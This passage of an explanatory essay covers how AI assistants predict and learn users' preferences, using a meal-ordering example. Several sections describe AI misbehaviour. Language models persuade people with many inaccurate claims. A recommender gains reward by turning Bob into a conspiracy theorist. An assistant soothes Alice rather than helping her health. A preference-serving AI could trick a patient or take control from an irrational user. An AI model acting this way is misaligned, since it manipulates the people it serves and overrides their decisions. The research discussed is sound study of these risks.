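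$$\rho_T = \mathrm{Corr}\big(Y - E[Y \mid T],\ \hat{Y} - E[\hat{Y} \mid T]\big),$$

where $Y$ is the person's answer, $\hat{Y}$ is her twin's answer and $T$ is the version of the experiment she saw. Subtracting the averages removes whatever the twins got right by knowing how people in general respond to each version.

The correlation for framing was 0.003, and the median across the experiments was 0.028. The highest was 0.260, in an experiment where the twins got the direction of the average effect wrong. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the remaining differences between people that the twins could account for. That share was less than 7 per cent in the best case and less than 0.1 per cent at the median.

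These twins ran on GPT-4.1-mini, a small model that newer ones have overtaken. A person's single answer is also noisy, so even an excellent twin would score well below 1. Wang and colleagues tested newer models on a study of how American Democrats and Republicans rate each other and how they think the other side would rate them. This is an easier case because a respondent's party is directly relevant. The best of six models, GPT-5.4, reached an average correlation of 0.222. Giving the models longer descriptions of each person, rather than party membership alone, did not consistently bring their group results closer to the human ones.

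Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, had language models read people's Facebook posts and then answer a 60-question personality test as those people would. Neither reading the posts nor reading more of them reliably made the answers more accurate. The models did better with people near the middle of each trait than with people at the extremes, whom they often placed near the middle. If most people are near the average, a model that rates everyone as average will have a low average error, but it will be wrong about anyone who is unusually anxious or outgoing. The test included GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, so newer models may do better.

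Twins do better on questions about people's circumstances. Kinzinger and Hartmann built theirs from the German Socio-Economic Panel, a survey that has followed people for 41 years and covers work, family, spending and time use. They tested the twins on 500 people and 183 questions whose answers they had held back. The best accuracy was 78.8 per cent, and the best correlation between twins and people was 0.590, compared with 0.197 in the new studies by Peng and colleagues. One likely reason is that facts about someone's life tend to be related. For example, if a woman has described her job, her rent and her children, you already know a lot about her income.

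Companies' customer records probably look more like this panel than like a laboratory experiment. In the panel, giving the twins more of each person's answers improved their accuracy, but by less and less. Most of the improvement came from the three quarters of questions whose answers varied most from person to person. A data limit that removed only the least informative quarter of a profile would therefore hardly reduce accuracy.

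The meal assistant may well be able to predict what its user will order on an ordinary Thursday. But to steer her, it has to predict how she would react to something new, and the twins predicted individual reactions poorly in new experiments.

### Changing political opinions in nine minutes

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, Science, 2025) directly tested how well 19 language models could persuade adults in the United Kingdom on 707 political issues. The published total for its three experiments is 76,977 participants, but many people took part in more than one, so the number of separate individuals was 42,357.

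Each participant rated her agreement with a political position from 0 to 100 and explained her view in writing. A model then argued for a position the researchers had assigned. The conversation could last from two to ten turns and took nine minutes on average. She then rated her agreement again. The researchers measured persuasion as the difference in average final rating between this group and a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Across all conditions, the models moved opinions by an average of 9.4 points.

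Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants a month after they had talked to GPT-4o and found that between 36 and 42 per cent of the immediate effect remained. A nine-point shift would have shrunk to between three and four points.

The researchers tried three ways of using personal data. They gave some models the participant's first rating and written explanation. They trained others on past conversations paired with nine more facts about the person, including age, education, party and trust in AI. They also gave these facts to a separate model that chose which reply to send. Together these methods added 0.43 points to a baseline effect of 8.5, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.22 to 0.64. No method added more than one point.

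Several other changes mattered more:

| Change | Points added | Effect without it |
|---|---|---|
| Personal data about the participant | 0.43 | 8.5 |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.29 | 8.3 |
| Reward model, open models | 2.32 | 7.3 |
| Reward model, frontier models | 0.63 | 9.8 |
| Conversation with GPT-4o instead of a 200-word message | 2.94 | 6.1 |

Telling the model to use facts and evidence made it about 27 per cent more persuasive than a basic prompt that only told it to be as persuasive as it could. Two strategies built around the listener did worse than the basic prompt: moral reframing, which appeals to the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which starts by drawing out the listener's views.

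The information used to persuade people was often wrong, which weakens the case that it appealed to their judgement. When told to use facts, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, and the share that were accurate fell from 78 to 62 per cent. Few people could check that many claims in nine minutes. However, the persuasion does not seem to have depended on the false claims. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive.

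The reward model is especially relevant to limits on prediction because it is a model of people. Hackenburg and colleagues built it by training a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a participant's belief would change, given the dialogue so far. At each turn, the persuading model produced at least 12 possible replies, and the participant saw only the one the reward model scored highest. Selecting replies this way made a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. On frontier models, the most capable commercial ones, it made no difference in the second experiment and added 0.80 points in the third. The weighted average was 0.63 points. The researchers suggest that frontier models' replies may be more alike, which would leave the reward model less to choose from.

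So predicting people did help to steer them, but population-level prediction helped most. The reward model could work without a profile of the participant, using only the current conversation and what it had learned from other people's conversations. If the meal company had a similar model of how customers respond to offers, it could still use that model on a customer after deleting her history.

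The 0.43 points also measure only part of what a model gains from knowing its listener, namely what a profile added to the conversation itself. Even without a profile, the models could read what each participant wrote, and someone who argues for nine minutes reveals a lot about what she believes and why.

### Experiments in which personal data seemed to help more

In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) used data that people cannot easily hide. Each of the 24 participants wore a virtual-reality headset and had four conversations with a chatbot, which argued against an opinion the participant held. In two of the conversations, the chatbot received measurements of the participant's heart rate and pupil size. Participants learned about this only halfway through the session.

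Before they knew, participants rated the chatbot 1.42 points more persuasive on a seven-point scale when it had the measurements. Across all four conversations, their opinions moved 0.57 points further towards the chatbot's position when it had the measurements than when it didn't. They moved at least one point towards it in 25 of 47 conversations with the measurements and 12 of 46 without them. As a share of the scale, 0.57 points is many times larger than the effect of personal data in the British experiments. But the 95 per cent interval runs from 0.06 to 1.07, so the true effect could be very small.

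The design also makes it hard to say what caused the difference. When the chatbot received the measurements, it was also told to infer the person's state and adapt its tone. It then asked fewer questions, with question marks in 68 per cent of its replies instead of 92 per cent, and this more assertive style may have been what persuaded people. The conditions also used different topics.

In an earlier test, judges who did not know which replies were which saw signs of emotional adaptation in nearly all the replies written with both the measurements and the instructions, but in only 15 per cent of those written with the instructions alone. This shows that the measurements changed the replies, but not that they made the replies more persuasive. Researchers could test that by keeping the instructions and giving the chatbot someone else's heart rate.

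After participants learned about the measurements, the difference in persuasiveness ratings shrank from 1.42 points to 0.33. Disclosure may have protected people, but tiredness or familiarity could also have contributed to the drop because disclosure always came at the halfway point. The ratings measure what people thought of the chatbot, and Wei and colleagues found no clear evidence that disclosure reduced the chatbot's effect on their opinions.

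Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, measured behaviour, though with very little money at stake. They gave Americans a ten-cent bonus and showed them six social media posts asking for donations to cancer charities. Some posts were generic. Others addressed the reader's combination of age group, gender, politics and religiosity, or deliberately the wrong one. People wrote half of the posts and GPT-4.5 wrote the rest.

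In the first experiment, with 658 participants, personalised posts did not raise significantly more than generic ones. In the second, with 642, personalised posts received 13.7 per cent of the bonus on average, compared with 11.1 per cent for generic posts. That is almost a quarter more, but the difference amounts to about a quarter of a cent.

It isn't clear that AI personalisation produced the gain. Caffier and colleagues used the same GPT-4.5 posts in both experiments but changed the human writers. The new writers addressed people like themselves and competed for a cash prize. In the second experiment, readers rated GPT-4.5's generic and personalised posts almost equally persuasive, at 4.94 and 4.93 out of 7. Its posts aimed at the wrong kind of reader scored 4.55, so using an inaccurate profile was worse than using none.

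Salvi and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4 with human debaters. According to Wei and colleagues, GPT-4 outperformed the humans when it had demographic facts about its opponent. To learn how much those facts contributed, researchers need to compare GPT-4 with and without them. The study included both versions, but with far fewer people than the British experiments. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, list 300 participants for each version's comparison with humans. With groups of that size, researchers could easily miss or overestimate a modest benefit from personal data.

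Hölbling and colleagues combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found no overall difference in persuasiveness between language models and humans. Only one of their 12 comparisons used personal data, so the average is weak evidence on whether such data make AI more persuasive.

### Why a profile may add so little

A profile helps a persuader only if different people respond best to different arguments and the profile reveals who responds to which. Let $\tau(m)$ be how far argument $m$ moves a person and $x$ be her profile. The gain from choosing an argument for each profile, instead of using the best single argument on everyone, is

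$$G = E_x\Big[\max_m E[\tau(m) \mid x]\Big] - \max_m E[\tau(m)] .$$

Suppose there are two arguments for a tax on sugar, one about children's health and one about the cost to hospitals. Half the public would move 12 points on hearing the first and 6 on hearing the second, and the other half would do the opposite. Using either argument on everyone would move opinion by 9 points on average. A profile that always identified the better argument for each person would raise this to 12, but one that did so only 60 per cent of the time would raise it to just 9.6. If each person responded equally to both arguments, even a perfect profile would add nothing.

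A small gain like the one in the British experiments could therefore mean that people respond to arguments in much the same way, or that they respond differently but the profiles predict those differences poorly. Hackenburg and colleagues take their results to support theories that people differ only a little in how they respond. The research on digital twins leaves the second explanation open, because if 14 demographic facts barely improve a forecast of someone's answers, they are unlikely to reveal which argument would persuade her.

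As assistants collect more data, personalised persuasion could become much stronger if poor profiles are what limit it now, but it never will if people respond alike.

### Assistants with months of history

In one short political conversation, withholding a participant's profile would have reduced the persuasive effect by about a twentieth. Removing the reward model used to choose replies would have reduced it by about a quarter on the open models. For this kind of system, limiting how it chooses replies could reduce persuasion more than limiting the data it holds about each person, at least when the underlying model is fairly weak.

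None of these experiments tested an assistant that had months of conversations with its user. The profiles contained demographic facts, a few attitudes or a few minutes of bodily signals. An assistant's history may include what a user worries about, whose advice she takes and which promises to herself she tends to break, and it would also show how she responded to earlier suggestions. The reward model in the British experiments was trained on tens of thousands of conversations with many people. A company could train a similar model on one person's reactions, trying different approaches over a year and keeping those that worked on her.

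The experiments also concerned the content of a message more than its timing. If the meal assistant's half-price dessert offer works, that is because a record of her Thursdays shows when she is hungry and the offer arrives then, not because it makes a clever argument. Political opinions may be a poor guide to such cases, because people can hold them for years without acting on them, while she can accept the dessert with one tap.

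Trust could increase the effect or reduce it. In the experiments, paid participants talked to an unfamiliar chatbot for a few minutes. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that people would hold such long political discussions without payment. Someone who uses an assistant every day already gives it her attention, and she may have stopped checking its advice. But she may also know its habits well enough to notice when it starts selling her something.

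Companies whose assistants have long memories could test, with users who agree to it, whether memory makes the assistants more persuasive. The assistant would argue for something harmless, such as going to bed earlier. It would have its usual memory with some users, no memory with others, and only the current conversation and a few demographic facts with the rest. If the full memory made it no more persuasive than the demographic facts did, there would be much less reason to delete the memory.

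## Why does an AI that learns what people want need to predict them?

An assistant that could not predict its user at all could not learn what she wants by watching her. To treat a dessert order as evidence that she wants dessert, it needs some idea of what she would order if she wanted dessert and what she would order if she didn't. Both of these are forecasts. If $r$ is a guess about what she wants, the rule for updating the guess is

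$$P(r \mid \text{choices}) \propto P(\text{choices} \mid r)\,P(r).$$

The last factor is how plausible the guess was beforehand. The factor before it is the probability that she would have made these choices if the guess were right, which can only come from a model of how she behaves. If a designer weakens that model to protect her from a seller, the assistant's evidence about what she wants also becomes weaker.

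### Working backwards from behaviour

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function, a rule that gives each outcome a number, and trains a system by trial and error to score highly. The rule for chess is simple, with 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. It is much harder to write one for scrambling an egg or planning someone's dinners. In 2000 the computer scientists Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced inverse reinforcement learning, which starts from observed behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it. Economists had been working on nearly the same problem since the 1980s, as Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

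Google Maps may be the largest published application of AI that learns what people want. Engineers fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips to learn how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Using it to recommend routes improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

A system that copies what people do can work well while conditions stay the same but fail when they change. Rawat and Rust describe a simulated four-legged ant that learned to walk by imitation and failed completely when researchers disabled two of its legs. An ant trained on an inferred reward developed a new way to crawl. Likewise, an assistant that has learned only that a user eats chicken on Thursdays can't suggest an alternative when the chicken shop closes. If it has worked out that the user wants something hot within half an hour, it can suggest noodles.

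### Choosing with noise

People do not always pick the option they value most, so most of these methods allow for some randomness. The usual formula, which Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) discuss in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, makes the probability of an option rise with the exponential of its reward:

$$P(c) = \frac{e^{\beta U(c)}}{\sum_{c'} e^{\beta U(c')}} .$$

Here $U(c)$ is the expected reward of option $c$, and $\beta$ measures how reliably the person chooses well. At $\beta = 0$ she picks at random, and as $\beta$ grows she comes closer to always picking the best option. AI researchers call this Boltzmann rationality, and economists call it the logit model. It is still in regular use. In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026), for instance, an assistant uses it to learn from a traveller's choices how much she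 cares about a flight's price, length, stops and departure time.

The two fields use the same formula but often explain the randomness differently. Economists assume the person always does what is best for her, and that her choices look random only because outsiders can't see everything that affects her, such as a bad day at work. Some AI researchers treat the randomness as mistakes by the person. An unusual choice of dessert is a good decision under the first explanation and a mistake under the second, even though both lead to the same predictions.

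For two options, the formula gives

$$\ln\frac{P(a)}{P(b)} = \beta\,\big[U(a) - U(b)\big],$$

so how often someone picks one option over another shows how much more she values it. Noise is useful here. A person who never made mistakes would choose soup over a rice bowl ten times out of ten whether she preferred it slightly or enormously. If she chooses it eight times out of ten, the two lapses tell the assistant something about the size of the gap. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) cites earlier research which found that irrationality can help a system infer rewards, as long as the system models it correctly.

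### Twenty dessert orders

Suppose the meal assistant has a record of twenty orders. The user placed ten in the morning, for delivery that night, and included dessert in two. She placed the other ten in the evening and included dessert in eight. To keep the arithmetic simple, let $\beta$ be 1 and the value of going without dessert be zero.

One model uses a single value, $v$, for dessert at all times of day. She ordered dessert in 10 of 20 cases, so $v = \ln(0.5/0.5) = 0$. Under this model, she is indifferent to dessert.

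Another model adds an evening term, $w$:

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{dessert})}{P(\text{no dessert})} = v + wE,$$

where $E$ is 1 in the evening and 0 in the morning. The morning orders give $v = \ln(0.2/0.8) \approx -1.39$. The evening orders give $v + w = \ln(0.8/0.2) \approx +1.39$, so $w \approx +2.77$. On this account she mildly prefers to skip dessert, and something about the evening pulls her strongly towards it.

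This model also predicts her better. On the score that researchers used for Centaur, where lower is better, it averages 0.50, against 0.69 for the model without the evening term. Twenty orders are too few to estimate the evening pull precisely, but its rough 95 per cent interval, from 0.6 to 5.0, is entirely above zero.

If the company dropped the time of day from its records, as some limits on data would require, the assistant would fall back on the first model and suggest dessert about half the time at any hour. With the evening term, it can ask her about dessert in the morning, or point out that her evening and morning orders differ. But a seller can use the same +2.77 to decide to ask in the evening, since moving the offer from breakfast to dinner multiplies the odds of a sale by 16, from one in five orders to four in five.

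A seller could use estimates like these to set prices. Rawat and Rust describe a 2026 study in which Lee and colleagues looked at which chapters readers of serialised fiction read or skipped, inferred what those readers wanted, and used the results to compare pricing policies. They found that a publisher could keep people reading and earn more by charging for the most gripping episodes and leaving the weaker ones free.

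### The same predictions from different wants

The better model still doesn't explain the +2.77. It may be temptation, in which case the morning orders show what she wants. It may be hunger, since dessert really is worth more to someone who last ate at noon. The morning orders may be mistaken because she underestimates at breakfast how tired and hungry she will be by eight. Or dessert may be no better in the evening but going without it may be worse, since choices reveal only differences in value. All four explanations fit the twenty orders equally well.

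Watching a person make more choices would not settle what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, assume that an observer already knows what a person will do in every situation. They then describe the person as a reward function, $R$, paired with a planner, $p$, which turns the reward into behaviour and contains all her good sense, biases and blind spots. A pair fits if $p(R) = \pi$, where $\pi$ is her behaviour.

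For any reward function, some planner can be paired with it to fit the person's behaviour $\pi$. A planner that ignores the reward and always produces $\pi$ is enough to prove this. Observers of rational people face a milder version of this problem, which they can often solve by watching the same person in enough different environments. That does not work if the person may be irrational, because a suitable planner can account for her behaviour in every environment.

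Scientists usually deal with an excess of explanations by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann tested whether that would help, measuring simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Take a user who skips dessert every morning and orders it every evening. These are some of the pairs that fit:

| What she wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| Less sugar | Well in the morning, badly in the evening |
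| More sugar | Badly in the morning, well in the evening |
| Nothing in particular | By a fixed timetable |
| Whatever she does at each moment | Perfectly |
| The opposite of whatever she does | As badly as possible |

The last three are absurd, but they are about as short as an explanation can be. In any pair that fits, applying the planner to the reward gives her behaviour, so no pair can be much shorter than a description of that behaviour. The last three consist of that description plus a line or two of code. The "more sugar" explanation reverses the sign of the reward in the "less sugar" one and adjusts the planner to match, so those two have nearly the same length. A preference for simplicity gives almost no reason to choose between them.

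These results hold for any programming language in which a few basic operations, such as reversing a sign, are short. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible explanation is longer than the absurd ones, because it has to record exactly how strong each bias is. For example, people will pay more for something after seeing an irrelevant high number, and a full account would have to explain why this affects them more with chocolate than with wine. The conjecture is plausible, but the meal assistant's problem does not depend on it, because the assistant cannot help her if it cannot tell whether she wants more sugar or less.

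The seller doesn't have this problem because he only needs to know whether she will order dessert in the evening, and every row of the table predicts that she will. As with the smart pantry, more records of her orders could make his forecast more accurate without revealing what she wants.

### Assumptions that separate wants from mistakes

People often agree about what someone wants and when that person is making a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions they did not get from observation alone. They call these normative assumptions, meaning beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as choosing reasonably.

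Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour assuming resource rationality, which means that people pursue their goals sensibly with limited time, attention and mental effort, and that many apparent biases result from those limits. An assistant that assumed this would give more weight to choices that someone had thought about for longer. It would probably give more weight to the morning orders than the evening ones, unless she had placed the morning orders in a hurry.

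*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes a program built on a similar idea. The program observes an agent collecting keys and opening doors to reach a coloured gem, and it assumes that the agent looks only a limited distance ahead. In one puzzle, the agent uses its first key to get closer to the blue gem, without noticing that it should have collected two other keys, and gets stuck. The program still infers that the agent wanted the blue gem. It was more accurate than a standard inverse reinforcement learning method in many kinds of puzzle. But eating a dessert is harder to identify as a failure than getting stuck before reaching the gem.

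A designer could instead state how far from ideal a person's behaviour can be. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) takes such a bound for each person it observes and keeps every reward function under which that person stays within the bound. The result is a set of possible reward functions, which reflects the uncertainty better than a single guess but may be large. The set always includes a reward of zero for everything, because every choice is then equally good. The designer also needs a way to determine the bound.

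Economists often fix the value of one option in advance. In the fiction study, the researchers set the value of giving up on the story to zero. Rawat and Rust call this kind of assumption "far from innocuous". If it is wrong, the model can fit past behaviour perfectly and still mispredict what people will do when conditions change. Rawat and Rust add that little work has been done so far on inferring the rewards of people who are only partly rational.

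### Testing people to find their biases

An assistant could also run experiments on its user. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyses when that would work. It covers someone who repeatedly chooses among options and learns from the results, such as a customer trying restaurants. The observer sees which restaurant she picks but not how good the meal was or what she thought of it.

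Suppose a restaurant serves a good meal half the time, and a customer remembers 40 per cent of its bad meals as good. She then remembers $0.5 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 70$ per cent of its meals as good. Her choices will follow the same pattern as those of a customer who remembers every meal correctly and whose restaurant is good 70 per cent of the time. Biechy and colleagues proved that, when the bias is fixed like this, someone who sees only the choices can do no better than guess which customer made them.

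Unlike a fixed bias, confirmation bias grows with confidence. The more certain the customer is that a restaurant is good, the more readily she explains away a bad meal. The observer can test for this by making her favourite restaurant serve her several bad meals in a row. An unbiased customer gives up on it, while a biased one keeps going back. If she was confident enough at the start and the run of bad meals is long enough, her next choice shows whether she is biased, with as small a chance of error as the observer likes. The same test can fail completely for a fixed bias. Whether an observer could detect confirmation bias just by watching remains an open question.

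The meal assistant would have to spoil several of its user's dinners to run this test. A gentler version of the test never overrides her choices, but it still interferes with what she gets. Someone who wants to limit prediction to protect autonomy may well find that interference more intrusive than a detailed order history.

Armstrong and Mindermann raise the possibility of looking inside the chooser instead. They imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a strong hand and calls his bet. She may do this because she wants his money and believes from the cards that she will win. Or she may do it because she is in love with him, believes from his confident manner that he has the better hand, and wants to flatter him by losing. If Alice were a computer program, an engineer could read the code to see which calculation it had made, as long as the variable names meant what they seemed to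 mean. For a human Alice, the engineer would need to read and interpret her brain, which hardly any limit on personal data would allow.

### Objections to treating choices as preferences

Even a correct account of someone's mistakes might leave out much of what matters to her. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to the idea that a reward function can represent what a person values, partly because people cannot easily compare some options. Someone might have to choose between staying in a democracy where she is likely to be poor and moving to a rich country with no political freedom. She may find neither option better and yet not regard them as equal. If they were equal to her, a small bonus for either one would settle the choice. The noisy-choice formula cannot represent this difference, so it would treat an even split between two options as indifference, as the first model did with the twenty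 desserts.

A ranking also omits the reasons for it. A customer might choose salad because it is cheap, because her doctor recommended it, or because she is eating with a friend who would comment on anything else. If the price doubles or the friend moves away, her order will depend on which reason she had. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore propose modelling a decision in stages, in which a person judges the options by several standards, weighs those standards against each other where she can, and then chooses. This model should better predict how she would respond to something new. A seller could also use it to learn which of her reasons to appeal to.

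Some wants span more than one moment. A standard reward function adds up the value of individual steps, so it has trouble representing a wish to keep a promise unless the system records the promise. The user who said on Sunday that she would eat less sugar may care about keeping her word, but no single dessert order shows this.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people have preferences on several levels, from tonight's dinner to the kind of life they want, and that it is unclear which level an AI should follow. It also argues that people partly construct their preferences through interaction, so an assistant that has suggested dinners for a year may be learning from tastes it helped create.

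These objections are strongest against a system that advises someone on how to live. They matter less for narrow tasks where people already make tradeoffs. Drivers, for example, weigh travel time against hills, and a reward function can describe that quite well. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept this and would keep the method for such cases. Ordering dinner seems to fall in between, since most meals involve only taste and price, but a few concern a person's health or her promises to herself.

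### Letting the person teach

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues including Dragan and Russell, describes two flaws in having an assistant learn only by watching. One is that a robot could learn its owner's reward function and adopt it as its own. A robot that watches someone make coffee every morning should learn that she wants coffee, but it should not want coffee itself. The other is that people behave differently when they are teaching. Making coffee as efficiently as possible is a poor way to show a robot how to do it.

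"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" treats learning what a person wants as a game between the person and a robot. Only the person knows her reward function, but both players are scored by it. The robot therefore gains by finding out what she wants, and she gains by showing the robot what that is.

In one of their examples, a person makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples. Then a robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.52 to her and a staple 0.48. If she were working alone, she would make two paperclips. A robot that assumed she was working alone, and started with no knowledge of her tastes, would infer a clear preference for paperclips and make 90 of them, worth 46.8. If she makes one of each instead, she loses 0.04 on her own work, but the robot can infer more accurately that she values the two about equally, and it makes 50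 of each, worth 50.

A robot still needs to predict a person who is teaching it, but it has to predict how she teaches. If the meal assistant's user orders three salads in a row to teach it something, an assistant that expects ordinary orders will conclude that she loves salad. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a faster way to solve these games without assuming that the human is perfectly rational. In their solutions, the person teaches and the robot interprets her actions as teaching, which requires a model of how she teaches. *Thoughts on Human Models* points out that the usual form of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning has a built-in model of the human.

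The game is part of a larger programme that Russell sets out in *Human Compatible* and elsewhere, and that Wright (2023) summarises in *Humanity Compatible*. Engineers normally give a machine a fixed objective, which a capable machine may pursue in ways that nobody wanted. Russell would have machines pursue people's own objectives while remaining uncertain about what those are. The less certain a machine is, the more reason it has to ask before it acts.

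A small calculation shows when the assistant should ask the user what she wants. Suppose that adding a dessert she wants is worth 1 to her, adding one she doesn't want is worth −2, and having to answer a question is worth −0.2. If the assistant thinks there is a 50 per cent chance she wants dessert, adding it without asking has an expected value of $0.5 - 1 = -0.5$. Asking first is worth $0.5 - 0.2 = 0.3$, so it should ask. At 95 per cent, adding the dessert without asking is worth 0.85 and asking first is worth 0.75. With these numbers, the assistant should stop asking once it is more than 90 per cent sure she wants dessert.

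An assistant's uncertainty about what a person wants protects her say in the matter only while the assistant predicts her imperfectly. The assistant can also stop asking too early, because a wrong theory of how she chooses can make it confident in a wrong answer. A designer who wants her to keep deciding may need to assign some value to asking her, beyond the information her answer provides.

Wright raises a Kantian objection to Russell's approach. A patient might refuse a treatment because she fears the pain, although she knows it would be best for her overall. An AI that aims to satisfy her preferences might decide that she "really" wants the treatment and then push or trick her into it. Wright thinks the AI should first respect her refusal and then help her with her fear. A defender of Russell could reply that the patient also prefers not to be tricked, and that her reward function should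 include this. Wright answers that the AI would then treat her like a child who refuses her medicine, because it would still value her decision only as a means to her overall good.

The practical worry is serious whoever is right about Kant, and a better model makes it worse. An assistant that has correctly identified the +2.77 as temptation has a reason to refuse its user a dessert on Thursday night, even though knowing that a choice is a mistake does not give it the right to overrule that choice. Armstrong and Mindermann also conclude, in an appendix, that a robot that served a person's preferences as well as possible would take control away from her whenever she was irrational.

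### Asking also takes a model

Even if the assistant asks her what she wants, it still needs to predict her, because answering is also something she does and the assistant needs some idea of how she answers questions. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that researchers have applied the noisy-choice formula to spoken remarks and stated preferences as well as to actions.

Suppose an AI assistant assigns a 50 per cent probability to a customer wanting to cut out dessert, and she says, "I'm trying to eat less sugar." Perhaps 60 per cent of people who want to cut it out would say this, as would 30 per cent of people who don't want to but feel they ought to. Her remark then raises the probability to 67 per cent. But if the assistant had just praised another customer's healthy choices, and this would lead 50 per cent of the second group to say the same thing, her remark would raise the probability to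 only 55 per cent. The assistant can interpret the same words correctly in both cases only if it can predict how people respond to praise.

Recent systems for learning from conversation work in much this way. *Where and What* (2026) treats what a shopper says as an action taken to reach a goal. For each item on display, it estimates how likely she would be to say that if she wanted that item. *QuickLAP* (2025) combines a person's words with her physical corrections to a robot's planned path. The correction shows what she wants, and the words help explain why. The system multiplies two predictions, one of how she would move the robot given her preferences and one of what she would say while doing so. If the meal assistant's user deleted a dessert from her cart without comment, the assistant would be unsure whether to suggest dessert on Saturday. If she also said "not on a weeknight", it could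 infer that she might want one then.

*User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) describes an assistant that takes notes on a user's preferences during conversations. It also keeps two running summaries of the user, resetting one at the end of each session and carrying the other over. This could keep the assistant from treating one evening's craving as a lasting preference. It would help less with a craving that returns every Thursday, because that looks much like a stable preference.

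Armstrong and Mindermann's result applies to speech too, because what a person says is part of her behaviour. A planner that makes her say the opposite of what she wants would also fit her words. They also point out that people's judgements of their own values can change with something as trivial as the order of the questions. To learn from her answers, the assistant has to assume that people mostly mean what they say, at least when they are calm and have no reason to pretend. That assumption is normative, but much less controversial than most theories of why people make the choices they do.

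Asking may also require less knowledge of the individual. The assistant might need only a population-level model of how people talk about food to interpret her answer, but it needed her orders and their times to find the evening pull in them. Asking also lets her help choose an assumption that even twenty thousand more orders could not supply, such as that her morning orders are the ones to trust. The assistant would still have to decide what to do if she said the opposite at a quarter to nine on Thursday.

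## When does learning preferences reward changing them?

A customer who asks for less sugar on Sunday and orders dessert on Thursday may have given in to temptation, or she may have changed her mind. If she changed her mind, her AI assistant may have helped to change it. When a system's own actions change what a person wants, the change is called an induced preference shift. A system scored on how well it pleases her can do well by learning what she wants and supplying it, or by making her want whatever is easiest to supply.

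*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who has health problems and tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she asks it to forget that instruction and order fast food. If the developers trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, it may have learned that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than urging her to eat well. Alice then ends up eating badly and feeling content, which would have horrified her when she gave the first instruction.

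### When the reward function can move

Engineers usually describe a task like this as a Markov decision process. It has states $s$, actions $a$, a rule for how actions lead from one state to the next, and a fixed reward function. The system looks for a policy (a way of choosing actions) that earns the highest expected total reward over a horizon of $H$ steps.

Carroll and colleagues add the person's cognitive state, $\theta$, which covers whatever in her affects how she judges the system's actions, including her tastes, beliefs and moods. They call the result a Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process. Its transition rule is

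$$T(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t),$$

so an action can change the person as well as the world. Each cognitive state also has its own reward function, $R_\theta$. The same dinner might score 8 under one and 2 under another, and nothing in the mathematics determines which score should count.

In their main example, a system can either show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing lets him return to his original view. The two views score the system's actions as follows:

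| | Show conspiracy theories | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's original view | −100 | +10 |
| Bob's view as a conspiracy theorist | +100 | −100 |

Recommender systems typically count clicks as they happen, which amounts to scoring each step by the view the person has at that step. Scored this way, the first exposure costs 100, because Bob still has his original view, and each later exposure earns 100. Over $H$ steps, constant exposure earns

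$$-100 + 100(H-1) = 100(H-2),$$

while doing nothing earns $10H$. With two steps, doing nothing wins by 20 to 0. With three, exposure wins by 100 to 30, and every further step adds 90 to its lead. For any horizon longer than two steps, the best policy is to make Bob a conspiracy theorist and keep him one.

Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result for a person whose view can change only once. If the system can earn a higher average reward per step after the change than it ever could before, causing the change will always earn more total reward over a long enough horizon, because the gain recurs at every step and eventually outweighs the one-time loss from changing her.

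Defending the policy on the grounds that Bob likes what he sees at every step but the first requires adding up scores from before and after his preferences change. This assumes that a point means the same to both versions of Bob, and it is hard to see how anyone could check that. Making his original objection stronger would not settle the matter either. If the first exposure scored −1,000 instead of −100, constant exposure would still have the higher total from the thirteenth step. If Bob could raise his objection enough to block the change, the later Bob could raise his own score in response.

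The same numbers also fit a case where many people would welcome the influence. When Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, she does not want her AI personal trainer to nudge her to exercise. Once she is exercising, she wants the nudges, including at times when she is tired. Someone might reasonably think that the trainer should nudge Diana and that the recommender should leave Bob alone, but a rule based only on the scores must treat the two cases alike. A fuller description could include the fact that Bob's new view rests on falsehoods, but someone would first have to decide that this matters.

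### Keeping the person as she was

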